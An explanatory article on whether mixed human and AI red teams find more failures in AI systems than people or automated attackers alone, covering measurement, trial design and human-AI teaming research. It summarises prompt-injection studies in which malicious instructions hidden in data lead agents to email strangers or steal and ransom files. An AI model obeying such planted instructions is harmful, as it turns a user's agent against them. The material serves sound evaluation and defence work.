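# Do mixed human and AI red teams find more failures than either alone?

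## What a mixed red team is and why the question is open

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it to find inputs or situations that make it fail, so that its makers learn of the failures before users or real attackers do. The attackers can be people, AI models or both. A mixed red team is any arrangement in which both people and models contribute to finding failures. OpenAI and Microsoft both work this way because they reason that people and automation make up for each other's weaknesses. But few researchers have measured whether a mixed team finds more failures than either the people or the models would find alone.

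The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. American planners kept the colours in their Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified systems. The practice spread to chatbots within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a public exercise. More than 2,000 people took part, according to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). Red teaming began as a way to question a whole plan, including whether to go ahead with it, and Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies have mostly narrowed it to finding flaws in a finished model. The narrower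 version is the one whose results researchers can count and compare.

### The parts of a test

A test has a target, an attacker, a goal, a judge and a report. As a harmless example, suppose an online shop with a chat assistant sells a rucksack. The listing describes the fabric as water-repellent and gives no other detail about water.

The target is the system under test, which here is the whole assistant: the language model, the shop's instructions to it and the product listings it can look up. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, warn that two applications built on the same model may be open to very different attacks, so testing the model alone can miss failures of the product.

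The attacker is the person or AI system that sends the messages. In the example, it poses as a customer planning a canoe trip and asks how waterproof the bag is. The assistant replies that the bag can survive full submersion, a feature not in the listing. The question isn't hostile. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work on Microsoft's AI red team, imitate ordinary users as well as malicious ones, and they think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident.

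The goal states which failure the attacker is trying to cause, in this case claims about a product that the shop's own data do not support. Goals can be much broader. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named area of risk with its own list of subcategories.

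The judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether a failure occurred. For the rucksack, the judge compares the assistant's answer with the listing and perhaps with the manufacturer's data sheet. If the bag can survive submersion, the answer was correct, though it may have been a guess. In their own experiment, Feffer and colleagues had a Google model score each reply on a ten-point scale and counted a score of six or more as a success for the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that model judges work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in fields like medicine or cybersecurity.

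The report records the failure so that someone else can check and fix it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual contents: the prompts and replies, the category of the problem, and a level of risk with the reasons for it. The tester in the example would file the conversation as a fabricated specification and note that a buyer could ruin a camera by trusting it. A valid finding is a reported failure that survives checking and does not duplicate another, so if ten testers report the same invented rating for the same bag, the shop has one valid finding.

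### People, automated attackers and the ways to combine them

A human team may consist of employees, outside specialists, paid crowdworkers or members of the public. Its members write their own messages, read the replies and decide what to try next. An automated attacker is a model or program that writes an attack, receives the result and tries again without a person in the loop. Some are general-purpose models working from a written prompt, and others are trained specifically to attack. Researchers now write mostly about automation. Of the 228 works that Feffer and colleagues collected, 190 describe automated approaches and 38 manual.

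People and models can combine in three main ways:

- In pooling, people and models search separately, and someone merges their findings afterwards.
- In assisted testing, a person does the attacking while a model suggests attacks, flags suspicious replies or drafts reports.
- In directed automation, a person sets goals, starting points or corrections, and an automated attacker does the searching.

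For the shopping assistant, pooling would mean running an automated attacker over the catalogue for a night, giving human testers a day with the same catalogue and combining their lists of failures. Park and colleagues built a system for assisted testing of this kind of target. One model proposes questions, another marks possible failures in the transcript and a third drafts the report, but the human tester chooses what to send and makes the final decision on what counts as a failure. Under directed automation, the tester who caught the invented rucksack rating might give that conversation to an automated attacker to look for the same fault in tents, jackets and phone cases.

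The line between directed automation and plain automation is blurry because someone has to write the automated attacker's instructions. Feffer and colleagues measured how much those instructions matter. They kept the attacking model and its method fixed, varied only its instructions, and sent 22,500 attacks to five target models. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they didn't, but the examples appeared only in particular sets of instructions, whose other features may explain part of the gap. Results reported for "models alone" therefore already reflect some human judgement. It is more useful to call automation directed only when people keep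 contributing after the search begins, or when they provide more than a standard set of instructions at the start.

### Synergy and augmentation

The claim that a mixed team "finds more" can mean two things, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give each a name. A combination shows augmentation when it does better than people alone. It shows synergy when it does better than people alone and also better than the AI alone. Write H for the score of the people, M for the score of the models and T for the score of the mixed team on the same test, with higher scores better:

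- augmentation: T > H
- synergy: T > max(H, M)

In a made-up example, people working alone find 12 valid failures in the shopping assistant, an automated attacker alone finds 30, and a mixed team finds 24, all on the same budget. The mixed team finds twice as many as the people alone, which is augmentation, but six fewer than the automated attacker alone, so there is no synergy. A shop that cared only about the count would do better to run the automated attacker alone.

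Now suppose the automated attacker were weaker and found only 8, while the people still found 12 and the mixed team still found 24. The team would now show synergy as well, but only because the models scored lower on their own. A study that compares testers with and without an AI tool doesn't measure that score. This omission does no harm while people are the stronger attackers, because any team that beats the people also beats the models. Once models are stronger, such a study can still show that the tool helps human testers, but not whether the team does better with them than the models would alone.

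Augmentation is still the right standard for some decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues point to settings where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A company that must keep people on its red team will want to know which tools make them better at red teaming, while a company deciding whether to include people at all needs to know about synergy.

### Why people expect the mix to win

The usual argument for mixed teams is that models supply volume and people supply context and new ideas. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) makes this argument and says the company used manual, automated and mixed methods. Automation could produce example attacks on a scale that people could not match, but automated attackers of the time tended either to repeat known attacks or to come up with new ones that did not work. OpenAI relied on people for knowledge of particular fields,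 languages and regional politics.

In OpenAI's accompanying white paper, Ahmad and colleagues describe how the company combined human and automated red teaming. Outside testers explored the image generator DALL-E 3 freely and found gaps in its safeguards, for instance around images that could be used for misinformation. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts modelled on theirs and used the enlarged set as a repeatable test. As an example of the surprises that human testers find, the white paper reports that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to. Human campaigns take time and money, and they can harm testers who spend their days with disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues hoped that better automation would free people for the areas where their work was most valuable.

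Microsoft arrived at much the same position because of its workload. By October 2024 its red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that fully manual testing had become impractical. The team built PyRIT, a software toolkit that generates variations on a prompt, runs known attack strategies and scores the replies. It can also repeat an attack many times, which helps because a model may fail on one attempt and not on the next. Bullwinkel and colleagues still insist that people should stay involved. They needed specialists to assess some outputs that neither they nor a model could evaluate. They also argue that what counts as harmful varies between cultures, and that only people can judge how a reply would feel to, for example, a user in distress.

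These are experienced teams' accounts of their own practice, and neither company compared a mixed team with automation alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that PyRIT covers more of the possible risks than a fully manual approach does, so their claim is about the benefit of adding automation to human work. Others would keep people involved for reasons that have little to do with how many failures are found. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) draws a parallel with content moderation and argues for automation that protects testers' well-being and lets them keep developing their skills.

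### Why the expectation is now in dispute

OpenAI's 2024 description of automated attackers is out of date. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that an attacker model of that name succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in one test, compared with 13% for people. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* relays Anthropic's report that its own automated system beat human results in 23 of 24 safety evaluations. With gaps that wide, a mixed team could find far more failures than people alone and still find far fewer than the AI alone. Having people spend time steering or second-guessing the AI might even reduce the number of failures found.

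The companies have not concluded that human red teamers are no longer needed. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on OpenAI's attacker, cautions that the result does not make the attacker better than people in every case, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. This limits the comparison, because both sides worked on scenarios that somebody had already chosen, and choosing scenarios is a large part of what people are supposed to be good at. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft was still enlisting universities, researchers and regional experts in July 2026. This recruitment shows that Microsoft expects outsiders to add something, but it is weak evidence that they do.

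Answering the question requires studies that compare people alone, AI alone and mixed teams, and few exist. Park and colleagues report that there is less research on human–AI collaboration in red teaming than on full automation. Their experiment compared 71 people working with and without AI help, so it can show whether mixed teams outperform people alone (augmentation) but not whether they also outperform AI alone (synergy). *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study of 17 practitioners in China, noted that nobody had fully examined how domain experts, red teamers, users and automated tools work together in the workplace.

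Research on human–AI teams in general has the same gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measurements of people working with generative AI, but only 171 included a score for the AI alone. In that subset, the combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Crucible, a platform of AI hacking challenges, provides one of the few red-teaming datasets that cover humans alone, AI alone and the two together. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses it to compare manual, automated and hybrid attempts.

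Readers cannot settle the question by comparing the human score from one paper with the machine score from another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers compare attack success rates, the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack produces the intended failure. They concluded that many of these comparisons are between unlike things or rest on measurements of low validity.

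## How to set up a fair comparison of human, automated and mixed teams

Researchers can use the same red-teaming logs to rank people, an automated attacker or a mixed team first, depending on what they count. They need to choose what to count before they see any results. They also need to decide what to compare the mixed team with, how to account for the resources each team uses, and how to assign and check the work.

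### What to count

Researchers can count four things:

- successful attempts: single messages or conversations that produced the failure sought
- broken scenarios: situations with a set goal in which at least one attempt succeeded
- distinct valid failures: valid findings, with duplicates counted once
- severity-weighted failures: distinct valid failures, each multiplied by a weight for the harm it could do

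Suppose three teams with equal budgets test the online shop's chat assistant on the same 40 scenarios, with these made-up results:

| Unit | People | Automated attacker | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Successful attempts | 60 | 400 | 240 |
| Success rate per attempt | 30% | 8% | 16% |
| Broken scenarios, out of 40 | 18 | 28 | 24 |
| Distinct valid failures | 15 | 14 | 21 |
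| Severity-weighted total | 51 | 22 | 45 |

The automated attacker leads on successful attempts and on scenarios broken, the human team leads on success per attempt and on severity, and the mixed team leads on distinct failures. The automated attacker comes last on distinct failures because it broke many scenarios through the same fault. For example, if the shop's assistant invents waterproof ratings for rucksacks, tents and jackets, that counts as three broken scenarios but only one distinct failure, because the shop has a single fault to fix.

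The severity row gives 5 points to a failure that could injure customers or cost them money, and 1 point to any other. The human team found nine serious failures and six minor ones, the mixed team found six and fifteen, and the automated attacker found two and twelve. The human team scores highest with these weights, but if serious failures were worth 2 points, the mixed team would beat it by 27 to 24. Researchers should set the weights in advance and publish the number of failures at each level of severity.

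The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, gives an example of the severity problem in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). Each scenario gives an AI agent an ordinary task and hides a malicious instruction in the data it reads. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task. The average success rate was 57% across five malicious tasks, including sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom for them. The theft succeeded less often than average, but CAISI argues that its low rate is no reason to ignore it.

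A unit can also be too coarse to distinguish between teams. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. A researcher who counted only "models broken" would get 13 out of 13 and could not tell which models were harder to attack.

Counting distinct valid failures most closely matches the claim that a mixed team "finds more". It also takes the most work, because somebody has to check every report and decide which ones describe the same fault. Counting broken scenarios takes less work and suits statistical tests, since each scenario has a yes-or-no result. A good trial would report both counts. Neither measures the broader questioning of a product's design that Majumdar and colleagues want from red teams.

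### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attacker, with certain resources, achieves a goal drawn from a certain set. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its own probability accurately. They give the analogy of a drug trial, where higher survival after two years on a new drug than after three years on an old one would not show that the new drug is better. For red teams, this means using the same goals, the same rule for repeated tries, and a judge that is equally accurate for every team.

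The rule for repeated tries can make the largest difference. If each try has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method was scored on the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the older method on a single reply. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a high randomness setting. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, sending each unaltered request once succeeded for 31% of them, and the best of 17 attack methods reached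 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the apparent benefit of a sophisticated attack might have come from trying 50 times.

Automated teams can try far more attacks than human teams. If both write equally good attacks, each with a 1% chance of working, a person who has time for 20 tries per scenario would break about 18% of the scenarios, while an automated attacker that makes 500 would break more than 99%. Allowing both the same number of tries would show who writes the better attack, but it would not help a company decide whom to employ, because making many tries cheaply is a real advantage of automation. A comparison at equal cost would include that advantage, so researchers should state whether they equalized tries or cost.

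Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the number of tries allowed can reverse a ranking. On one small model, attack method A succeeded on 64% of 50 requests and method B on 32%. They then gave B more tries and A fewer, so that each could produce at most five candidate replies. A fell to 16% and B rose to 66%. The change also cut A from five parallel searches to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal. They also did not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. They recommend plotting success against budget instead of reporting it for a single budget. Such a curve would be especially useful for comparing human and automated teams, since people might lead after an hour but trail after a week.

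The choice of judge can change a ranking just as easily. Nguyen and colleagues gave one family of attacks a success rate of 96.0% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a model judged whether the reply helped with the request. This moved the attack from first of eight to last. Of 50 replies they examined from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

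Giving every team the same judge does not fully solve this. If the judge correctly flags a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of acceptable replies, the measured rate is:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge correctly labels 80% of each system's replies. The measured failure rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first system and misses more failures on the second. The same could happen when two teams attack one system. Some automated attacks use strings of nonsense text, which may draw confused replies that a model judge wrongly labels as harmful. Researchers can test for this by having people check a sample of replies from each team and calculating the judge's error rates for each team separately.

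The teams must also have the same goals, and achieving a goal must count as a real failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. Answering clearly broke the rules for one request, was borderline for seven and was acceptable for two. Several were only questions about whether the model could do something. Goals can also differ because people often choose their own targets, while an automated attacker works through a list. If people pick hard scenarios out of curiosity, their success rate will fall for reasons unrelated to skill.

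Chouldechova and colleagues apply these conditions only when somebody uses the rates to rank teams, attacks or systems. A team that sets out to show that a failure is possible needs only one good example.

### What to compare the mixed team with

To show synergy, a mixed team has to find more failures than either people alone or models alone. A harder baseline is the number of distinct failures that people and models find when they work separately on the same total budget and pool their results. Interaction helps only if a team whose members work together finds more than that. A team can show synergy and still fall short of the pooled baseline, because two different searchers tend to find different failures whether or not they communicate.

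*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) uses a version of this test for question answering. It estimates the probability that a person alone would answer correctly, h, and the probability that the model would, m. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is correct with probability:

1 − (1 − h)(1 − m)

It then scores the actual human–AI pair on a scale where 0 equals the better of the two alone and 1 equals this ceiling. In red teaming, suppose people break 40% of scenarios and an automated attacker breaks 60%. The ceiling is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4, or 76%. A mixed team that breaks 70% beats both but scores only 0.63, and the people and the attacker would have broken more scenarios by working separately.

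When the task is answering questions, the ceiling is hard to reach because someone must decide which of two conflicting answers is right. In red teaming, a failure that either side finds counts if it survives checking, so pooling can reach the ceiling if the independence assumption holds. In practice, people and models may both succeed on easy scenarios and both fail on hard ones, which would lower the ceiling. The formula also assumes that both searchers work at full effort, but in an equal-cost comparison each would have only part of the budget.

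Psychologists have used the pooled baseline since the 1950s to study brainstorming. Alex Osborn, who popularised the method, claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this, researchers compared interacting groups with "nominal groups". They made each nominal group by combining the ideas of people who had worked alone, counting repeated ideas once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

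In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, 48 schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some talked in groups of four, and others worked alone and had their ideas pooled afterwards to form "nominal groups" of four. An assistant removed repeated ideas without knowing which kind of group had produced them. When the instructions stressed individual performance, nominal groups averaged about 84 ideas and talking groups 32. The nominal groups also had more good ideas, 13 against 3, although average quality was about the same.

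In their fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms with lights that signalled when another member was speaking. Groups whose members had to wait for silence produced 38 ideas if they could hear one another and 46 if they could not. Groups that could ignore the lights produced 103, close to the 106 from people who worked alone. Waiting for a turn therefore accounted for most of the loss. Each condition had only three groups, but the gap between waiting and not waiting was very large. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a review of three decades of this research, also identifies turn-taking as the major cause. Miller (2009) also found a sizeable advantage for nominal groups in a study of 105 student groups.

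Software inspection is closer to red teaming than brainstorming is, because inspectors look for actual defects. Bianchi, Lanubile and Visaggio, in *A controlled experiment to assess the effectiveness of inspection meetings*, had more than a hundred undergraduates inspect requirements documents individually and then meet in teams. Pooling the individual lists gave better results than the meetings, which turned up some new defects but lost more. Most of the lost defects had been found by only one inspector. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* reports the same advantage for pooled lists among 31 teams, for every class of defect. This kind of loss would be serious for a mixed red team, because the main reason to use both humans and AI is to catch failures that only one of them can find.

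It is less clear how far the brainstorming results carry over to people working with AI, because a model does not have to wait for a person to stop talking. Turn-taking is also much less of a problem when people type their ideas at the same time. *Electronic Brainstorming* argues that large groups working this way do better than nominal groups, while small ones gain nothing. *The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* replies that the evidence for large groups, meaning nine or more people, is not strong enough. A mixed red team of one tester and one model would count as a small group in both papers.

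Working with AI may also stop people from thinking of things the model would not. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, measured how far each idea lay from the common clusters of ideas. When asked for unusual uses of a fork, people working alone ranged more widely than people working with GPT-4, though the two groups came from separate samples and may have differed in other ways. People's uses for a brick also ranged more widely than those of 66 models, and the ideas furthest from the models' were rated more original. In *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025), an experiment with 24 participants, adding a generative model to groups of three reduced the number of ideas the people contributed, with no significant change in quality.

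*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that groups of people and AI agents did better on a word-guessing task than groups of only people or only AI. Both people and AI changed their strategies when they worked together, which suggests that the interaction itself affected the results. Players could use the feedback from each guess to choose the next one, much as red teams can use a chatbot's replies to plan their next attack. Interaction may therefore help red teams more than it helps people listing uses for a fork, but only a trial with a pooled arm could show whether it does.

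### Equal cost and the break-even overlap

Adding a person to an automated attacker without reducing the automation budget will rarely lower the number of failures found. The useful comparison is between spending money on people and spending the same money on more automation.

Suppose an automated attacker with the full budget finds 50 distinct failures, and that people with the full budget would find fewer. With half the budget each, people find 20 and the automated attacker finds 42. Some failures appear on both lists, so the pooled total is:

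20 + 42 − overlap = 62 − overlap

The pooled total is 62 minus the number of shared failures, and automation alone finds 50, so pooling finds more only if fewer than 12 failures are shared. With 8 shared failures the pooled total is 54, with 12 it ties at 50, and with 16 it falls to 46.

The threshold depends on how many failures the automated attacker finds with the second half of its budget. That half raises the total only from 42 to 50, because the attacker has already found most of what it can find. If the money goes to people instead, they must add more than 8 new failures for the mixed team to find more overall. They find 20, so up to 11 of those can be duplicates.

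The result depends heavily on how quickly the automated attacker runs out of new failures. If it found 30 with half the budget and 50 with all of it, the pooled total would be 50 minus the overlap, so adding people could not beat automation alone, even with no overlap. If it found 46 with half, people would need only five new failures. To estimate the break-even point, a study must therefore run the automated attacker at both budgets. It should also try more than one split, since people might be worth their cost with a tenth of the budget but not with half. Only data on real searches can show whether people and models find the same failures.

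A team that works together should be compared with the combined total from separate human and automated searches, as well as with automation alone. If the overlap is 8, the separate searches find 54 different failures. A directed team that finds 52 does better than the automated attacker's 50, but the company would have found two more by having the people and the attacker search separately.

All of this assumes that the researchers have counted everything each team used. Human costs include recruitment, training and pay. Automated costs include computing, the time engineers spend setting up the attacker and any helper models it calls. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two methods that draw the same number of replies from the target can still need very different amounts of computation. Researchers should also count the time spent checking reports. If an automated attacker produces 1,000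 reports and each takes a person ten minutes to check, the "models alone" team has used about 167 hours of human work. Researchers also need a rule for one-off costs, such as training an attacker that the company will reuse on its next ten products. They could report the result with and without these costs.

### The trial

The trial needs four arms with the same total budget:

- people alone
- an automated attacker alone
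- people and an automated attacker searching separately, with their findings pooled
- people and models working together in one specified arrangement, such as directed automation

In the mixed arm, all testers should work with the AI in the same way. If some receive suggestions from a model while others steer an automated attacker, the result will be an average of two different methods.

Researchers should assign testers to arms at random. If testers choose for themselves, the people who are best at using AI will probably pick the arm that has it. Each tester should stay in one arm, since anyone who moved would bring what they had learned about the target. The researchers should also reset the target between teams.

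Every arm needs the same chance to prepare. When CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for that model on a random set of tasks and tested them on held-back tasks, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. A trial that gave its human testers a week to study the target but ran the automated attacker with its default settings would mostly measure the difference in preparation. Holding back tasks, as CAISI did, also prevents a team from scoring well with attacks that work only on the tasks it practised on.

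The people who check the reports should not know which arm produced them. Diehl and Stroebe's assistant worked this way, but red-team reports are harder to disguise because a model's writing style may reveal the source. The researchers can put all findings into one standard form and mix them in a single queue. If a model judges the findings, it should not be the model that guided the automated attacker's search, because the attacker may have learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

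The researchers also need to write down in advance what counts as a duplicate, because someone who has seen the results could easily choose the rule that favours their preferred team. One workable rule is that two reports describe the same failure if a single fix would stop both. Under a looser rule, all invented product features might count as a single failure, while under a stricter one, each product might count separately. The choice changes each arm's total and the overlap between arms, and in the worked example, merging a few reports could decide which arm wins.

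Planting faults before testing starts lets the shop measure how much each team misses, which a list of found failures cannot show directly. The shop could put 20 faults into the assistant, for example by adding a false returns policy to one product's data or removing a safety warning from another's. Each arm's score is then the share of the 20 it finds. The faults must vary in kind and severity, and somebody outside the competing teams should design them. Planted faults may still be easier to find or stranger than natural ones, so their results belong in a separate column.

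Small trials cannot settle the question. Suppose one arm truly breaks 60% of scenarios and another 75%. A standard calculation gives the number of scenarios each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting that gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)²

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.4275 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 149

That is about 150 scenarios per arm, or 600 for four arms with separate sets of scenarios. With only 40 per arm, an observed gap of 15 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +35 points, so the trial could not show which arm was better. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 60% versus 65%, would take nearly 1,500 scenarios per arm.

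The figure of 150 scenarios per arm is enough for one comparison, which should normally be between the interacting team and the pooled one. A trial that makes three comparisons, and corrects for the added chance of a false alarm, needs about 200 per arm. The calculation also assumes that scenarios are independent, but they are not when one tester attacks several. If each tester handles ten scenarios and differences between testers account for a tenth of the variation in results, the trial needs about 285 scenarios per arm instead of 150. The automated arm tests only one attacker even with hundreds of scenarios, and a different model could give a different result. Researchers can recover some of the lost precision by giving all four arms the same scenarios and comparing results scenario by scenario, because differences in difficulty then affect every arm equally.

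## What experiments on human–AI teams show in general

On average, people working with AI do better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found this in a 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. They included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task, and found 106 in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions, so the analysis covers 370 comparisons.

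### Gains over people, losses against the better partner

The experiments scored performance in different ways, such as accuracy, error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g, which measures a difference in units of the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores between participants:

g = J × (team's mean score − baseline's mean score) ÷ standard deviation

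J is slightly less than 1 and corrects for the fact that small samples tend to exaggerate differences. Suppose 20 testers working with a model find 14 failures each on average, 20 testers without one find 12, and the standard deviation is 4. The difference is half a standard deviation and J is 0.98, so g is 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means the team did worse than the baseline.

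Against people alone, the combinations scored 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is clear augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74% of people without it. Small experiments reported larger gains than big ones, a pattern that can arise when disappointing results go unpublished, so the true figure may be lower. Against the better of the person and the AI, the combinations scored −0.23, and here Vaccaro and colleagues saw no sign of missing studies. The synergy score varied widely with the task and the partners:

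| Comparisons | Number | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| AI explained its output | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
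| AI showed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| Subtasks assigned in advance | 4 | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

Decision tasks require a number or a choice among fixed options, while creation tasks require open-ended work, such as a piece of text. The difference in results between the two was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks could easily be zero. Explanations and displays of confidence made no significant difference, although researchers had given both a lot of attention.

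Results differed most depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

This may also account for part of the apparent advantage of creation tasks. On those tasks the combinations beat AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by only 0.52, so people must usually have been the stronger partner. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately, so we cannot tell from their figures whether creation tasks favour teams or whether the AI of 2020 to 2023 was bad at them.

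Only three experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance, and two produced synergy. In one, physical therapists corrected the features an AI system used to assess a patient, and accuracy reached 93%, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, a model classified the images on which it was expected to beat a person, and people classified the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. In the third, people edited summaries that a model had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries that people wrote from scratch scored 5.8.

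### The same AI accuracy with opposite results

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative strength with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who kept the design, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks. These included spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

If errors are independent, an ideal team that picks the right answer whenever either partner has it would score:

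- hotel reviews: 1 − 0.27 × 0.45 ≈ 88%
- birds: 1 − 0.27 × 0.19 ≈ 95%

The same assumption gives a rough idea of how well each team settled its disagreements. Suppose a team is right whenever both partners are right and wrong whenever both are wrong. Its score then depends on the cases where exactly one of them is right:

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
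| Together | 69% | 90% |
| Ideal team | 88% | 95% |
| Cases where exactly one partner is right | 48% | 36% |
| Share of these the team must settle correctly to match the better partner | 69% | 61% |
| Share the team settled correctly | 60% | 86% |

On the hotel reviews, people could have matched the AI by always accepting its answer, but their overrides left them four points below it. On the birds, they gained nine of the fourteen points available above their own score. The last four rows are estimates because they assume independent errors, and real errors are rarely independent.

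### When a combination can beat both partners

A team can beat both of its members only if they make different errors and someone or something can tell whose answer to trust.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much human and AI errors differ by having people and image-recognition programs label 4,800 distorted pictures and state their confidence. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs. The correlation in confidence was about 0.4 between a person and a program, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. Mixed pairs therefore provided more new information than two people or two programs, and they were generally more accurate. This advantage sometimes disappeared when the program was much weaker than the person. Because a statistical model combined the answers, the results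 may be better than people would achieve by looking at a program's advice and deciding for themselves.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved that a team of a person and an algorithm cannot beat both partners under either of two conditions. They divide cases into kinds and assume that the team's error on each kind lies between the person's and the algorithm's. The first condition is that one partner is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. The second is that the team gives the person's judgement the same weight every time.

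Their example is a doctor and an algorithm grading the severity of a disease. There are two equally common kinds of patient, and the figures are average errors, so lower is better:

| | Doctor | Algorithm | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar skills: first kind | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Similar skills: second kind | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Similar skills: average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Different skills: first kind | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
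| Different skills: second kind | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Different skills: average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor's average is the same in both halves of the table, and so is the algorithm's. In both halves, the doctor gives her own view a weight of 25% for the first kind of patient and 75% for the second. The team beats the algorithm only when the partners' strengths differ more sharply, so it is hard to tell from overall averages whether a weaker partner is worth having.

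When the AI is the stronger partner, the condition for a gain is simple. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved that if the team never departs from an answer on which both agree, it beats the AI exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong:

team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of AI errors corrected − share of right answers spoiled

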